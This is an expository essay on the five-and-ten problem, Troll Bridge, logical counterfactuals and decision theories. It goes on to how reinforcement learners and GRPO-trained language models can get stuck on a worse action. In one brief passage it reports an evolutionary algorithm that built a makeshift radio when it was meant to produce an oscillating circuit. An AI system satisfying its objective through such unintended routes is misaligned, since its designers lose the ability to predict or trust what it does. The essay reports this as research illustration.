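4. **Take each action at random with probability ε.** This is ordinary exploration. The surprise now comes from an outside source of randomness and no longer from the agent's own probabilities.

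The chain obscures an important change in what the troll does. In an agent with consistent logic, the first two rules never fire, so the troll never blows up the bridge. But an exploring agent sometimes crosses at random, and the troll then destroys the bridge.

Demski's exploring agent faces the bridge repeatedly. With a small probability it explores, tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. Otherwise it follows the chicken rule and then expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, or if PA is inconsistent. Suppose PA proves that crossing brings −10 in some round, and the agent crosses in that round. Since crossing looked worse than staying, the agent must have crossed either because it was exploring or because it gave crossing probability 0 and followed the chicken rule, which would mean that PA was inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge in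 both cases, so Löb's theorem applies as before.

Once the agent accepts this proof, it crosses only when it explores, and every such crossing ends in an explosion, so its new experience agrees with the proof. In the five-and-ten problem, taking the ten once would have given the agent the evidence it lacked, but here experimenting gives it evidence for the wrong conclusion.

### Can an agent with a good record suddenly stop?

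Demski claims that an exploring agent that gets its probabilities from a logical inductor may cross the bridge for a long time, reliably getting 10, and then stop crossing when it finds the Löbian proof. Until then, it appears to be learning that the bridge is safe. Demski says that this case is more complicated than the others and omits the proof of this claim, so the result is not established.

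*Passing Troll Bridge* examines which logical inductors would fail in this way, with payoffs of 1 for crossing, 0 for an explosion and 0.5 for staying. An inductor whose probabilities jump to 100% as soon as the theorem prover proves a sentence probably ends up refusing to cross. An ordinary inductor appears able to fail too, because it limits each trader's bets according to how much the trader could lose. A trader can't lose by buying shares in a sentence that has already been proved, so it may buy any number of them. If a proof appeared that crossing was bad, such a trader could overwhelm all the others, and the agent would stay. This provides the step from "provable" to "true" needed to apply Löb's theorem.

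The post then changes the design so that traders can exchange only a limited number of shares at a time. A rich trader can now keep betting that crossing is safe and hold its estimated value above 0.5, even if there is a proof that crossing is bad. The agent would cross despite the proof, so "if it is provable that crossing is bad, crossing is bad" no longer follows, and the Löbian proof never appears. The rich trader therefore helps the agent here, although one kept it from taking the ten in Garrabrant's example.

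This solution assumes that the theorem prover doesn't report explosions sooner than safe crossings, and it relies on an unproved conjecture that a trader who keeps making losing bets will probably never catch up with a much richer opponent. The post calls the design "horribly hacky". Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, accepts that a looser connection between beliefs and proofs can block the argument but finds this unprincipled. If an agent ignores a proof, others can make a sure profit by betting on the result, so every ordinary standard for good beliefs favours tightening the connection, but here tightening it makes the agent's decisions much worse.

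*Passing Troll Bridge* also affects the case of the two bills. If traders can buy unlimited shares in a proved sentence, one who sees a proof that the ten pays ten dollars can outbid the rich trader who says it pays nothing. The post concludes that this loophole invalidates the supposed proof that some logical inductors settle on the five and others on the ten. It still states a strong suspicion that one could steer any logical inductor to either bill by choosing the order in which theorems arrive. Garrabrant's example is therefore less secure, and seems safest where no proof of the ten's value arrives before the agent has to choose.

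### Is the agent being unreasonable?

Several readers of *Troll Bridge* defended the agent or doubted the proof. One commenter thought the reasoning sounded quite sane in plain English. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so has proved that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up and the agent had better stay.

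Demski replied with an example from chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. But the player thinks that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the remaining moves. The player therefore rejects a winning move because of what it would suggest about the person making it. Demski argues that one should first work out what a move leads to, without assuming that only a poor player would make it.

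The commenter answered that a player who isn't sure of the checkmate may sensibly follow the rule of thumb that such sacrifices usually fail. Demski conceded this, and also that the proof-search agent may be closer to the sensible player than to the foolish one. Demski still rejects circular reasoning in which the move is bad only because the player would go on to blunder, and the player would blunder only because the move is bad. The probabilistic agent seems to reason this way. It could have crossed as a calculated risk, and apart from the proof it had no reason to think crossing was a mistake.

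I think this is the right place to draw the line, and it matches condition 3.

Another commenter argued that someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, because this agent crosses only if its logic has failed. But the commenter said the agent itself needs a different kind of "if" while it is deciding, one that covers only the effects of its choice. Demski agreed. Some defenders of proof-search agents disagree and hold that the agent controls whether PA is consistent. Demski thinks the first version of the problem depends on whether they are right.

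A commenter whom Demski calls Stuart objected that the argument depends on what the agent does by default. That is true of Eisenstat's simpler agent with the two bills. If it took the riskier action by default, it would take that action whatever it proved, and taking it would reveal nothing about its logic. Demski replied that it is worrying enough if an agent's good sense depends on its default, and that one can adapt the troll to the agent. If the probabilistic agent crosses in a tie, for example, the troll can blow up the bridge after a tie as well, and the proof works again. Demski admits that with an adapted troll, one can no longer complain that the proof-search agent thinks it controls the consistency of arithmetic. The complaint about circular reasoning still applies.

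Andrew Jacob Sauer raised two objections about agents that don't know every logical truth. The first was that an agent with sensible doubts about logic would cross, because crossing has a positive expected value and the agent doesn't need a proof. Demski answered that an uncertain agent still accepts proofs, so if the Löbian argument works, the agent will find it and become certain of its conclusion. Demski later added the probabilistic version to the post to show how this happens.

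Sauer's second objection concerns the meaning of "provable". If it means that PA contains a proof, the agent might cross because it hasn't found that proof, and the argument breaks down. If it means that the agent's own search finds a proof, the search can prove only finitely many things, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. Demski chose the second meaning and replied that a limited theorem prover can still prove a version of Löb's theorem about itself. Critch's bounded theorem supports this, as another commenter noted. But Demski acknowledged that the argument then needs further assumptions, since nothing guarantees that a limited search will find the right proof. Extending the result to agents of this kind is therefore plausible but not fully proved.

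### Learners that don't reason about proofs

These objections leave Demski with a choice between two problems. The chicken rule protects an agent from the original spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common than anything like Troll Bridge, but exposes it to this new one. Demski suggests that the solution may be a full theory of logical counterfactuals, or that Troll Bridge may just be too hard and agents will have to accept failing it.

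Demski doesn't extend the result to every kind of agent, however. A typical reinforcement learner estimates the value of its actions from the rewards it has received, without proving anything. It needs no chicken rule, but it does explore, so a troll can blow up the bridge whenever the learner crosses to explore. If the learner starts with a low estimate of the value of crossing, it will cross only to explore, see the bridge blow up every time, and never learn that crossing is safe when it isn't exploring.

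But a learner that starts with a high enough estimate of the value of crossing will cross, get 10, and keep crossing because the result confirms its estimate. Whether it succeeds depends on its starting estimate, while the agents that reason logically refuse to cross whatever probability they first gave to being inconsistent. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* requires, as its first test of a genuine Troll Bridge, that crossing be impossible for the agent regardless of its initial beliefs.

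A harsher troll could also punish any crossing not justified by a record of safe crossings. Every learner would then fail, since none could build up the record without crossing first. But this version doesn't meet Demski's second test, that the agent should seem to have a way out if only it would take it. The bridge would always explode, so an agent would be right to avoid it.

So Demski takes Troll Bridge to be about agents that reason logically, but it may eventually apply to trained systems too. In the comments on the 2021 post, Demski expects a highly capable reinforcement learner to use logical reasoning internally, even if its learning algorithm makes no explicit use of logic. One could then ask how the trained agent crosses the bridge. Demski finds it plausible that training would solve the problem by discarding whichever internal models fail, while leaving the problem unexplained.

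## Is the mistake in the proof search or in the meaning given to "if"?

Program A's mistake could be acting on proofs about its own code, or it could be treating "if" as the material conditional, which makes any statement beginning "if I take the ten" true whenever A does not take the ten. The chicken rule keeps the material conditional and changes how the agent acts on proofs. Other repairs give "if" a new meaning, but their supporters disagree about which one an agent needs.

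### Setting the action from outside

The simplest diagnosis is that the material conditional was the wrong meaning to give "if". *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives an example in which a rational agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If you learn that she picked up the $1, you should suspect that she had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would have been poorer. Someone making a choice needs the second kind of reasoning, because the first works back from the act to its causes.

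Causal decision theory keeps only the second. In the version based on Judea Pearl's work, the agent has a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. To predict an action's effects, the agent performs an intervention, which means cutting the arrows that lead into the action and setting the action directly. For the two bills, one arrow runs from the agent's code to its action and another from the action to the payoff. With the first arrow cut, setting the action to 10 gives ten dollars and setting it to 5 gives five. Even if the agent knows that its code returns 5, this no longer conflicts with taking the ten after the cut, so no conclusion follows merely because its premise is false.

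A forum post proposes something similar for proof-search agents. The universe becomes a program that takes an agent as its input. Let A₅ be a program that behaves like A but returns 5 in this decision, and let A₁₀ be the same with 10. The agent then looks for a proof of a sentence without any "if":

$$U(A_5) = x \;\text{ and }\; U(A_{10}) = y$$

A still returns 5 if it finds a proof with x > y, and 10 otherwise. The spurious sentence would now be "U(A₅) = 5 and U(A₁₀) = 0". A proof of it would still make A take the five but would not make the sentence true, because A₁₀ takes the ten whatever A does. The step from "provable" to "true" fails, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply and A takes the ten.

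This agent still has its proof search, its source code and even the rigged rule that responds only to proofs in favour of the five, yet it takes the ten. So proof search is harmless when it is applied to the right sentences. But the material conditional isn't the only cause of the failure either, since agents with the chicken rule use it and also take the ten. The original failure requires both a conditional that is true by default when its premise is false and an agent that can prove the premise false.

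### What an intervention leaves out

One reader replied that the proposal is basically causal decision theory, and so might fail on the problems that proof-based agents were meant to solve. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the drawback with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two deterministic programs that know they are identical. Intervening on one player's action does not change the probability p that the other cooperates. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Defecting looks better by 1 whatever p is, so both programs defect and get 1 each, when they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated. The calculation includes impossible cases in which a program cooperates while its exact copy defects.

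The forum post acknowledges a related failure. Suppose the opponent reads the agent's code and cooperates only if its own cooperation is what makes the agent cooperate. A version of the agent that always cooperates fails this test, as does one that always defects. The agent expects the opponent to defect in either case, so it defects too. The post's solution is to require other agents to treat a prior commitment the same as a decision made on the spot. That may be a sensible norm, but the designer of one agent can't impose it on the others.

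Many decision theorists think it is rational to defect against a copy. For them, intervention solves the five-and-ten problem and gives up nothing of value. Soares and Fallenstein disagree in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), and they also doubt that a causal agent would correct itself if it could rewrite its own code. Their agent does rewrite itself to cooperate if it gets the chance before someone copies it, because the copy will inherit the change. After the copying, it regards the other program as independent and changes nothing.

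This leaves the agent open to blackmail by anyone who has its original code. In one example, a researcher can release a virus that will cost both sides $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and will release it only if confident of being paid. The agent could rewrite itself so that it never pays. But the researcher's prediction is based on the old code, so the agent considers it causally independent of anything it does now and leaves its code unchanged.

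A second difficulty is how to construct the graph. A detailed description of a machine contains transistors but no single item called "the action". You can treat a group of transistors as the action, but this discards information that may matter. For example, if the agent can overheat and some actions take more computation than others, it isn't obvious that a graph with one node for the action can represent the danger.

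Interventions also describe worlds in which the code does one thing and the machine does another. One critic imagined a demon that destroys the universe if it finds a violation of physics. Physics is never violated, so the demon never acts and shouldn't affect anyone's choices. But suppose a causal agent includes the demon in its graph and is certain that its own code returns 5. Setting the action to 10 would then violate physics, so the agent expects that taking the ten would destroy the universe, and it takes the five. This meets all four conditions. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that intervention avoids the problem only if nothing downstream reacts to the intervention itself.

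### Asking what another program would earn

Benson-Tilsen briefly mentions another way out. If utility depends only on the action returned, the agent can consider what another program would earn in its place. The program that always returns 10 does return 10, so a conditional with this premise can't be true merely because the premise is false. PA proves that this program earns ten dollars. Since only the action matters, A would also earn ten dollars by returning 10.

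Benson-Tilsen accepts that substitution assigns every policy the correct value, and sets it aside only because the aim was to model agents that recognise copies of themselves by deduction. Substitution doesn't model this because it assumes the agent has already been separated from the rest of the universe. Demski and Garrabrant point out that we make this division, which they call "most of the work", when we describe a decision problem with a hole for the agent and then try different agents in it.

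When Newcomb's predictor runs the agent's code, there are two such holes, and substitution works only if someone has marked both. Otherwise the agent must first find its copies. Soares and Fallenstein note that a copy might be written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. An agent that derives consequences from its own output can skip this step.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a more general form of substitution. Suppose an agent with decision function d asks how much it would earn by using each function on a list instead of d. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has predicted d. To keep the prediction in line with the choice, the agent must imagine that everyone who predicts d does so as if d behaved like the function on the list. The agent is then supposing that d returns something it does not return, which substitution was meant to avoid.

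### Supposing the impossible

The third diagnosis is that agents can't avoid such suppositions and need a theory of them. If A's code returns 5, then "A() = 10" is false in the way 2 + 2 = 5 is false, and no change in the agent's surroundings would make it true. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise a counterpossible. Demski and Garrabrant observe that needing counterpossibles rules out most existing accounts of counterfactuals. On the best-known accounts, whether a conditional is true depends on the closest possible worlds in which its premise is true, and here there aren't any.

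Soares and Fallenstein tried to formalise decisions of this kind in two ways. The first adds nodes for the outputs of algorithms to Pearl's graphs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, one node for A() has arrows to both players' actions. The agent cooperates because setting this node to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate and gives the agent 2, while setting it to "defect" gives the agent 1. In the five-and-ten problem the agent takes the ten, as it does with an ordinary causal graph.

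But someone has to draw the graph. If an opponent copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the graph needs a separate source of randomness for the opponent. Other programs may behave like the agent without referring to it, or act on a rough model of what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein have no general rule for how changing the output of one algorithm should affect the others.

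The second attempt is the search from the best outcome down, described earlier. It needs no graph, because the universe is a program that contains the agent, and the effects of "A() = a" follow from that program's code. Against an identical opponent, the agent first looks for a proof that some action yields a payoff of 3 and finds none, since both players always choose the same action. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates.

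The proof search reads "if" as the material conditional, which gives the right answers only when the agent reasons about itself. The same search can recommend the wrong action when it is applied to a program that always returns Low. Soares and Fallenstein ask what it would mean for such a program to "choose" High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

Functional decision theory, the proposal of Yudkowsky and Soares, follows the first route. The agent asks which output of its own decision function would be best:

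$$\mathrm{FDT}(P, G, x) = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(P, G, x) = a)\big)$$

Here P contains the agent's probabilities, x is what it has observed, V is the value of the outcome, and "do" stands for an intervention. G is a graph of dependencies, including logical ones. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 99% accurate, setting the function's output to "one box" changes both the choice and the likely prediction. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth $11,000.

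Ideally the theory would include an operation that takes any logical sentence, true or false, and describes what would be the case if it were true. Yudkowsky and Soares say it isn't clear how to define one, so they take the graph G as given. They say that how to discover the dependencies in such a graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. With the two bills, a functional agent takes the ten because someone has supplied a graph in which taking the ten leads to ten dollars. The theory doesn't explain how the agent could find that out itself.

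They consider the gap technical rather than philosophical. They argue that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that an agent needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how someone's prediction of its action would change. The second point is more persuasive than the first, because a mathematician doesn't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas program A's trouble starts when it can prove which bill it takes.

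Reading "if" as conditional probability doesn't by itself solve the problem. In the evidential theory that Yudkowsky and Soares use for comparison, the agent doesn't consider actions to which it gives probability 0. Citing the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, they note that one can therefore make such an agent do anything by choosing what it is certain of at the start. If it is certain that it will take both boxes, it takes both. By the same rule, an agent certain of taking the five would take it without ever evaluating the ten.

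### Why proof length does not pick out the right "if"

Perhaps one could keep PA's conditionals and sort the real ones from the spurious ones. Garrabrant's proposal, introduced with Troll Bridge, did this by length of proof. Here are the two programs in Eisenstat's counterexample, from *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*:

```
U():
    if A() = 1:
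        if PA is consistent, return 10
        otherwise, return 0
    otherwise, return 5

A():
    if PA proves (A() = 1 → U() = 10), return 1
    otherwise, return 2
```

PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0" as follows:

1. Suppose that A returns 1 and U does not return 0.
2. By the code of U, PA is consistent.
3. By the code of A, the search succeeded, so PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10".
4. PA can confirm that it has this proof, and therefore proves that A returns 1.
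5. From lines 3 and 4, PA proves that U returns 10. U does so only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
6. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, which contradicts line 2.
7. So if A returns 1, U returns 0.

PA doesn't prove the opposite conditional, "A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0", because some models of PA contain a "proof" of a contradiction. In those models the agent's search succeeds trivially, A returns 1 and U returns 0. The claim that action 1 would yield 0 therefore passes Garrabrant's test, and so does the claim that arithmetic would be inconsistent if the agent took action 1.

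Even if intuitions about impossible situations aren't worth much, Eisenstat argues that someone unsure whether the action would bring 10 or 0 should still be surprised by a test that is certain of 0. The fault can also be traced to line 3, which Eisenstat calls causally backwards. Pearl's interventions cut this kind of link between an effect and its cause, but Eisenstat concludes that logic still lacks a good equivalent.

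In the version with a limited search, the long proof of "A() = 1 → U() = 10" consists of running A and observing that it returns 2. This conditional gives the answer we wanted, but that is as much an accident as getting the wrong answer, since the conditional is true only because A() = 1 is false.

The missing operation would have to separate an action from the reasoning that produced it, while keeping the action connected to the agent's copies and predictors. Causal intervention makes the separation, and proof search keeps the connection.

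### Doing without impossible worlds

Jessica Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* argues that there may be no such operation, because anyone who reasons about a logically incoherent world for long enough will reach a contradiction. Taylor's example is a robot that learns its source code, takes action X, and later runs the code and finds that the output is X. The robot still wants to say that it could have taken Y.

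Taylor's first alternative is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. While the robot is deciding, it doesn't yet know its action, so it can use material conditionals to compare its options. Once it knows its action, all the conditionals about Y, the action not chosen, are true by default and so no longer useful. Taylor acknowledges that this doesn't eliminate spurious counterfactuals, since an agent may become certain of its action too early and then act on that certainty.

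Taylor prefers the second alternative, in which the robot would have had different source code if it had taken Y. The imagined world is then coherent, but it differs from ours at an earlier point, because the programmers must have written different code. An agent choosing between the two bills may prove that its code returns 5. The proof doesn't prevent it from considering the ten, because when it does so it supposes that it has different code. Taylor concludes that the chicken rule is unnecessary.

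A critic in the comments replied with a repeated version of the two bills, in which going left has always paid ten dollars. To evaluate going right, the agent must imagine a version of itself that goes right despite this experience. The most likely worlds containing such a program might be very different from ours, and going right might pay 100 dollars there, in which case the agent would go right. This reverses the usual error, because the agent's inference about itself raises its estimate of the worse action. The example fails condition 2 for the same reason as Drescher's.

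Taylor answered that it is even stranger to imagine a program that maximises utility and still picks the worse option, but agreed that the idea is not fully worked out. The critic later found the idea more plausible but still expected it to fail. The critic suggests treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division, so that an action with probability 0 can still have a value. The critic claims that a suitable evidential agent would then be safe from both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge, but gives no proof.

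### People take the ten

Demski and Garrabrant think the lack of an agreed meaning for "if" matters even though they don't expect machines to fail in this way. They argue that the puzzle would remain even if counterfactuals were subjective and each agent invented its own, because real agents do something when they make decisions, and we can't yet say what it is.

Demski and Garrabrant's evidence is that people have no trouble choosing between the two bills. Even someone who thinks "I'd have to be blind" to take the five still turns it down. A formal agent can turn down the ten in the same way, and Demski and Garrabrant find it hard to see how a person could do that.

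One reader of such examples suggested that people selectively ignore facts, imagining that they hold the other bill without asking how they came to take it. Someone replied that this seems right, but that the hard part is specifying which facts to ignore. In a graph, this means specifying which arrows to cut.

People may also be more prone to the mistake in the cosmic-ray story than the example suggests, since it is hard to make when the options are two bills on a table. Someone might make it by thinking "I'd have to be mad to leave this job" and then counting the consequences of madness among the drawbacks of leaving.

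### Does this bear on trained systems?

Some sceptics deny that program A makes a mistake. One pointed out that the code includes no claim to find the best action, so the program does exactly what it should. The reply was that someone had once seriously proposed a program much like it, and that it looks reasonable to anyone who hasn't heard of spurious proofs. The contributor who expected almost any other design to avoid the problem was later reminded that an evidential agent certain of taking the five has no defined value for taking the ten. The contributor then agreed that the problem was broader than it had seemed, but still thought it hard only for particular systems.

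A more serious objection concerns systems that learn from rewards. Their designers decide what counts as an output, and the environment calculates the reward from that output. Such a system is in much the same position as Demski and Garrabrant's video-game player, who presses buttons and watches the screen without being part of the game. Training tries out different policies and favours those that earn more. This amounts to comparing what other programs would earn in the agent's place, which is the method that Benson-Tilsen accepts as correct for problems like the two bills. A policy that takes the ten earns more than one that takes the five, and training can reveal this without any proof about the policy's code. On this view, the exhaustive search for proofs about oneself is program A's least realistic feature and also the cause of its failure, so the failure is no evidence about systems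 that don't search this way.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar dispute between a theorist and a programmer. The programmer complains that nobody could run the theorist's model. The theorist answers that the model is meant to explain something that also occurs in programs people can run. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist, but they concede that what makes a model impractical sometimes also makes it too unlike the thing it is meant to explain. They are discussing a different idealised agent, but a sceptic can raise the same objection to program A.

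The objection has two weak points. It depends on the agent taking the ten often enough during training to learn its value. It also attributes the mistake to exhaustive proof search, but Garrabrant's market agent undervalues the ten without using proofs to choose.

Soares and Fallenstein defend the theory on other grounds. They argue that without a precise account of a good decision, we can't be confident in a practical method just because it has passed its tests. They don't offer the theory as a source of practical algorithms. They cite an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to produce an oscillating circuit but instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. This is a good reason to want theory as well as tests, but it is weaker support for a theory of counterfactuals in particular, because the surprise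 had nothing to do with how the algorithm valued actions it did not take.

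## Can a policy trained by reinforcement learning get stuck on the five dollars?

A system can learn from rewards what the ten is worth only if it sometimes takes the ten. If its policy, the rule that gives each action a probability, never selects the ten, the system never receives the larger reward and can keep taking the five for as long as it runs.

### A learner with two estimates

The simplest reinforcement learners keep one number for each action, an estimate Q of the reward it brings. After taking action a and receiving reward r, the learner moves that action's estimate part of the way towards r:

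$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,\big(r - Q(a)\big)$$

The learning rate α sets how far an action's estimate moves. This is Q-learning for a choice with no later consequences. The learner takes whichever action has the higher estimate.

Suppose both estimates start at 0, α is 0.1, and the learner tries the five first. Its estimate for the five rises to 0.5. Since 0.5 is more than 0, the learner takes the five again, and the estimate rises to 0.95 and keeps rising toward 5. The learner never tries the ten, so its estimate for the ten stays at 0.

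Now let the learner explore on one step in ten by tossing a fair coin between the bills. It then takes the ten once every 20 steps on average. Its estimate for the five has nearly reached 5 after the first few dozen steps, so the estimate for the ten has to pass 5 before the learner changes its mind:

| Times it has tried the ten | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the ten | 1.00 | 1.90 | 2.71 | 3.44 | 4.10 | 4.69 | 5.22 |

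That takes seven tries, or about 140 steps. From then on the learner takes the ten on 95% of steps and earns 9.75 dollars per step on average. But if the coin happens to pick the ten on the second step, the estimates are 1 for the ten and 0.5 for the five, and the learner switches at once.

High starting estimates would make exploration unnecessary here. If both estimates start at 20, each try lowers the estimate for the bill the learner took. The estimate for the five drops below 10 after 11 tries, but the estimate for the ten can never drop below 10, so the learner ends up taking the ten.

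Conditions 3 and 4 of the test hold for the learner that starts at 0 and doesn't explore. The low estimate makes it refuse the ten, and refusing keeps the estimate low. But conditions 1 and 2 fail, as they did for the diner misled by a review, because the 0 was there before the learner had chosen anything and neither of its two estimates represents which action it takes. The learner's estimate is also false, unlike program A's conditional about the ten, so every try of the ten would improve it.

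### Beliefs that play never tests

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes this kind of trap in game theory. Each player responds as well as they can to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. Their beliefs about moves that nobody makes can be wrong, and they never see anything that contradicts those beliefs, however often they repeat the game.

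An employee who is sure that her boss would fire her for asking for a raise never asks, so she never learns that the boss would have agreed. In a Nash equilibrium she would ask, because her strategy would have to be the best response to what the boss would actually do.

Likewise, someone who believes that the ten-dollar bill is worthless takes the five, gets five dollars as expected, and learns nothing about the ten. Garrabrant's market has a similar problem, because bets on the ten lapse whenever the agent takes the five.

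Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine narrow the concept by letting players use what they know about their opponents' payoffs to form beliefs about untested moves. If the employee knows that replacing her would cost the boss far more than giving her a raise, she has a reason to doubt that she would be fired, even without asking for the raise. Eisenstat's repair for the market similarly corrected the value of an untaken action by reasoning instead of by trying it.

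Self-confirming equilibrium covers conditions 3 and 4 but does not restrict where the false belief comes from. The belief could come from a rumour, an arbitrary starting value or a spurious argument about oneself.

### When the reward depends on the policy

So far, exploration has reliably solved the problem because the learner gets ten dollars whenever it takes the ten, no matter how often it does so. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell et al., 2021) drops that assumption. In its "Newcomblike decision processes", rewards and later situations can depend directly on the policy as well as on the action.

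They illustrate this with self-driving cars. Suppose a car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so the experiment may favour careful driving. But once many self-driving cars are on the road and people know they are always careful, drivers may start cutting them off. Careful driving then does worse than it did in the experiment.

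Bell and colleagues call a policy "strongly ratifiable" if no other action would do better under it. Their main result is that a value-based learner can settle only on such a policy if its estimates become accurate and it increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. In Q-learning, the estimates become accurate in the long run if the learner keeps trying every action, its learning rate falls suitably, and small changes in the policy make only small changes to the environment.

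With ordinary bills, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take the ten every time, so a learner of this kind can't settle on the five. For a learner that may stop exploring, the actions it still takes only have to be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this requirement, including "always take the five".

A game in the paper shows that a learner can get stuck even if it never stops exploring. The learner and an opponent each choose an action, and the opponent draws its action from the learner's own policy. They get nothing unless their actions match, and matching on one action gives each player twice as much as matching on the other. If we multiply the payoffs by five, each player gets 10 when both take the ten and 5 when both take the five.

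Suppose the learner favours the five and explores as before, so that it takes the ten on 5% of steps. Its opponent does the same. The rewards are then, on average:

$$\text{five: } 0.95 \times 5 = 4.75 \qquad\qquad \text{ten: } 0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$$

The learner measures both values correctly and stays with the five. More tries at this rate make it more confident that the ten is bad. The ten would look better only if the policy already took it more than a third of the time. "Always take the ten" is also strongly ratifiable and pays twice as much, but the learner cannot reach it in small steps.

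Of the cases with simple learners, this is the closest to the five-and-ten problem. Refusing the ten makes the low estimate true, as it does for program A, and the estimate is low because of what the agent itself usually does. But condition 1 still fails, because the opponent has this information and the learner sees only the rewards. As with Garrabrant's variant of the two bills, a causal decision theorist wouldn't call any single choice a mistake.

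Other problems of this type prevent a learner from settling on any policy. In Death in Damascus, you choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death, who can predict your policy, goes to whichever city he expects you to be in. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the higher estimate can't do that. It favours one city until Death's visits there make the other look better, then switches, and keeps switching forever.

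Softmax learners can mix actions, because they give each action a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value. In simulations of a lopsided version of Death in Damascus, Bell and colleagues found that these learners reached the right mixture if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But they also constructed a problem with three actions in which softmax learners provably almost never settle, because the rewards push them away whenever they come close to the one ratifiable policy. For a version of rock-paper-scissors in which losing is penalized ten times as much as winning is rewarded, they offer only a conjecture and a few simulated runs, in which the learners cycled between actions for longer and longer periods.

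One way to avoid getting stuck is to assign values to whole policies instead of single actions. In the matching game, such a learner would compare 10 for "always take the ten" with 5 for "always take the five". *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies this idea to small problems, including Newcomb-like ones, with an agent that evaluates each policy by the lowest expected reward the agent considers possible.

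### Answers that a language model never samples

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train large language models (LLMs) to reason. In the most common form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to a problem, and a program checks each one, giving a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then adjusts the network to make the rewarded answers more likely.

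A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has no table of estimated values. It compares each answer with the others in its group:

$$\text{advantage of answer } i = \frac{r_i - \text{average reward in the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}$$

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the model takes the five in all 16 samples of a group, for example, every reward equals the average and the update changes nothing. If it takes the ten in one of them, that sample's advantage is about 3.9, and each of the others gets about −0.26. A single sample of the ten is therefore enough for a strong correction, but if the model takes the ten only once in 10,000 samples, only about one group in 625 will contain it.

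Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested what happens when none of a model's attempts are correct. Three small language models learned two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. The models could do either operation almost perfectly but had never been trained on a problem that mixed them. On 150 new mixed problems, none of the models produced a correct solution in 64 attempts per problem. Qu then trained them with GRPO on mixed problems, rewarding only fully correct solutions. For comparison, Qu trained other copies of the models on 100 worked examples of mixed problems before applying GRPO.

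| Model | No mixed examples: success before and after GRPO | 100 mixed examples: success before and after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% |

The two Qwen models had both skills they needed and still learned nothing from 150 rounds of training. Gemma seemed equally unlikely to learn beforehand, but it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, a success rate that could be as low as one in about 21,000. Qu found this only by going back over the training logs, but it suggests that a very small chance of success can be enough for a model to learn.

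*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) makes the same connection to classical exploration, arguing that training succeeds only if the original model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability.

The Qwen models are stuck in roughly the same way as the learner that never tries the ten. They have a tiny or zero probability of producing the right answer, but no false estimate of its value. GRPO uses the sampled answers and their rewards, and does not treat an answer's low probability as evidence about that answer. So this failure does not meet the first two conditions either.

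### Does training make good answers rarer?

A model may also start with some chance of giving a good answer and lose it during training. Researchers check for this by comparing the trained model with its base model on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models from several families with their reinforcement-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead of its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while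 the share of problems solved within 256 attempts kept falling.

Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's randomness to match the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems than the base model. Using 32 samples per problem instead of 8 during training helped only slightly.

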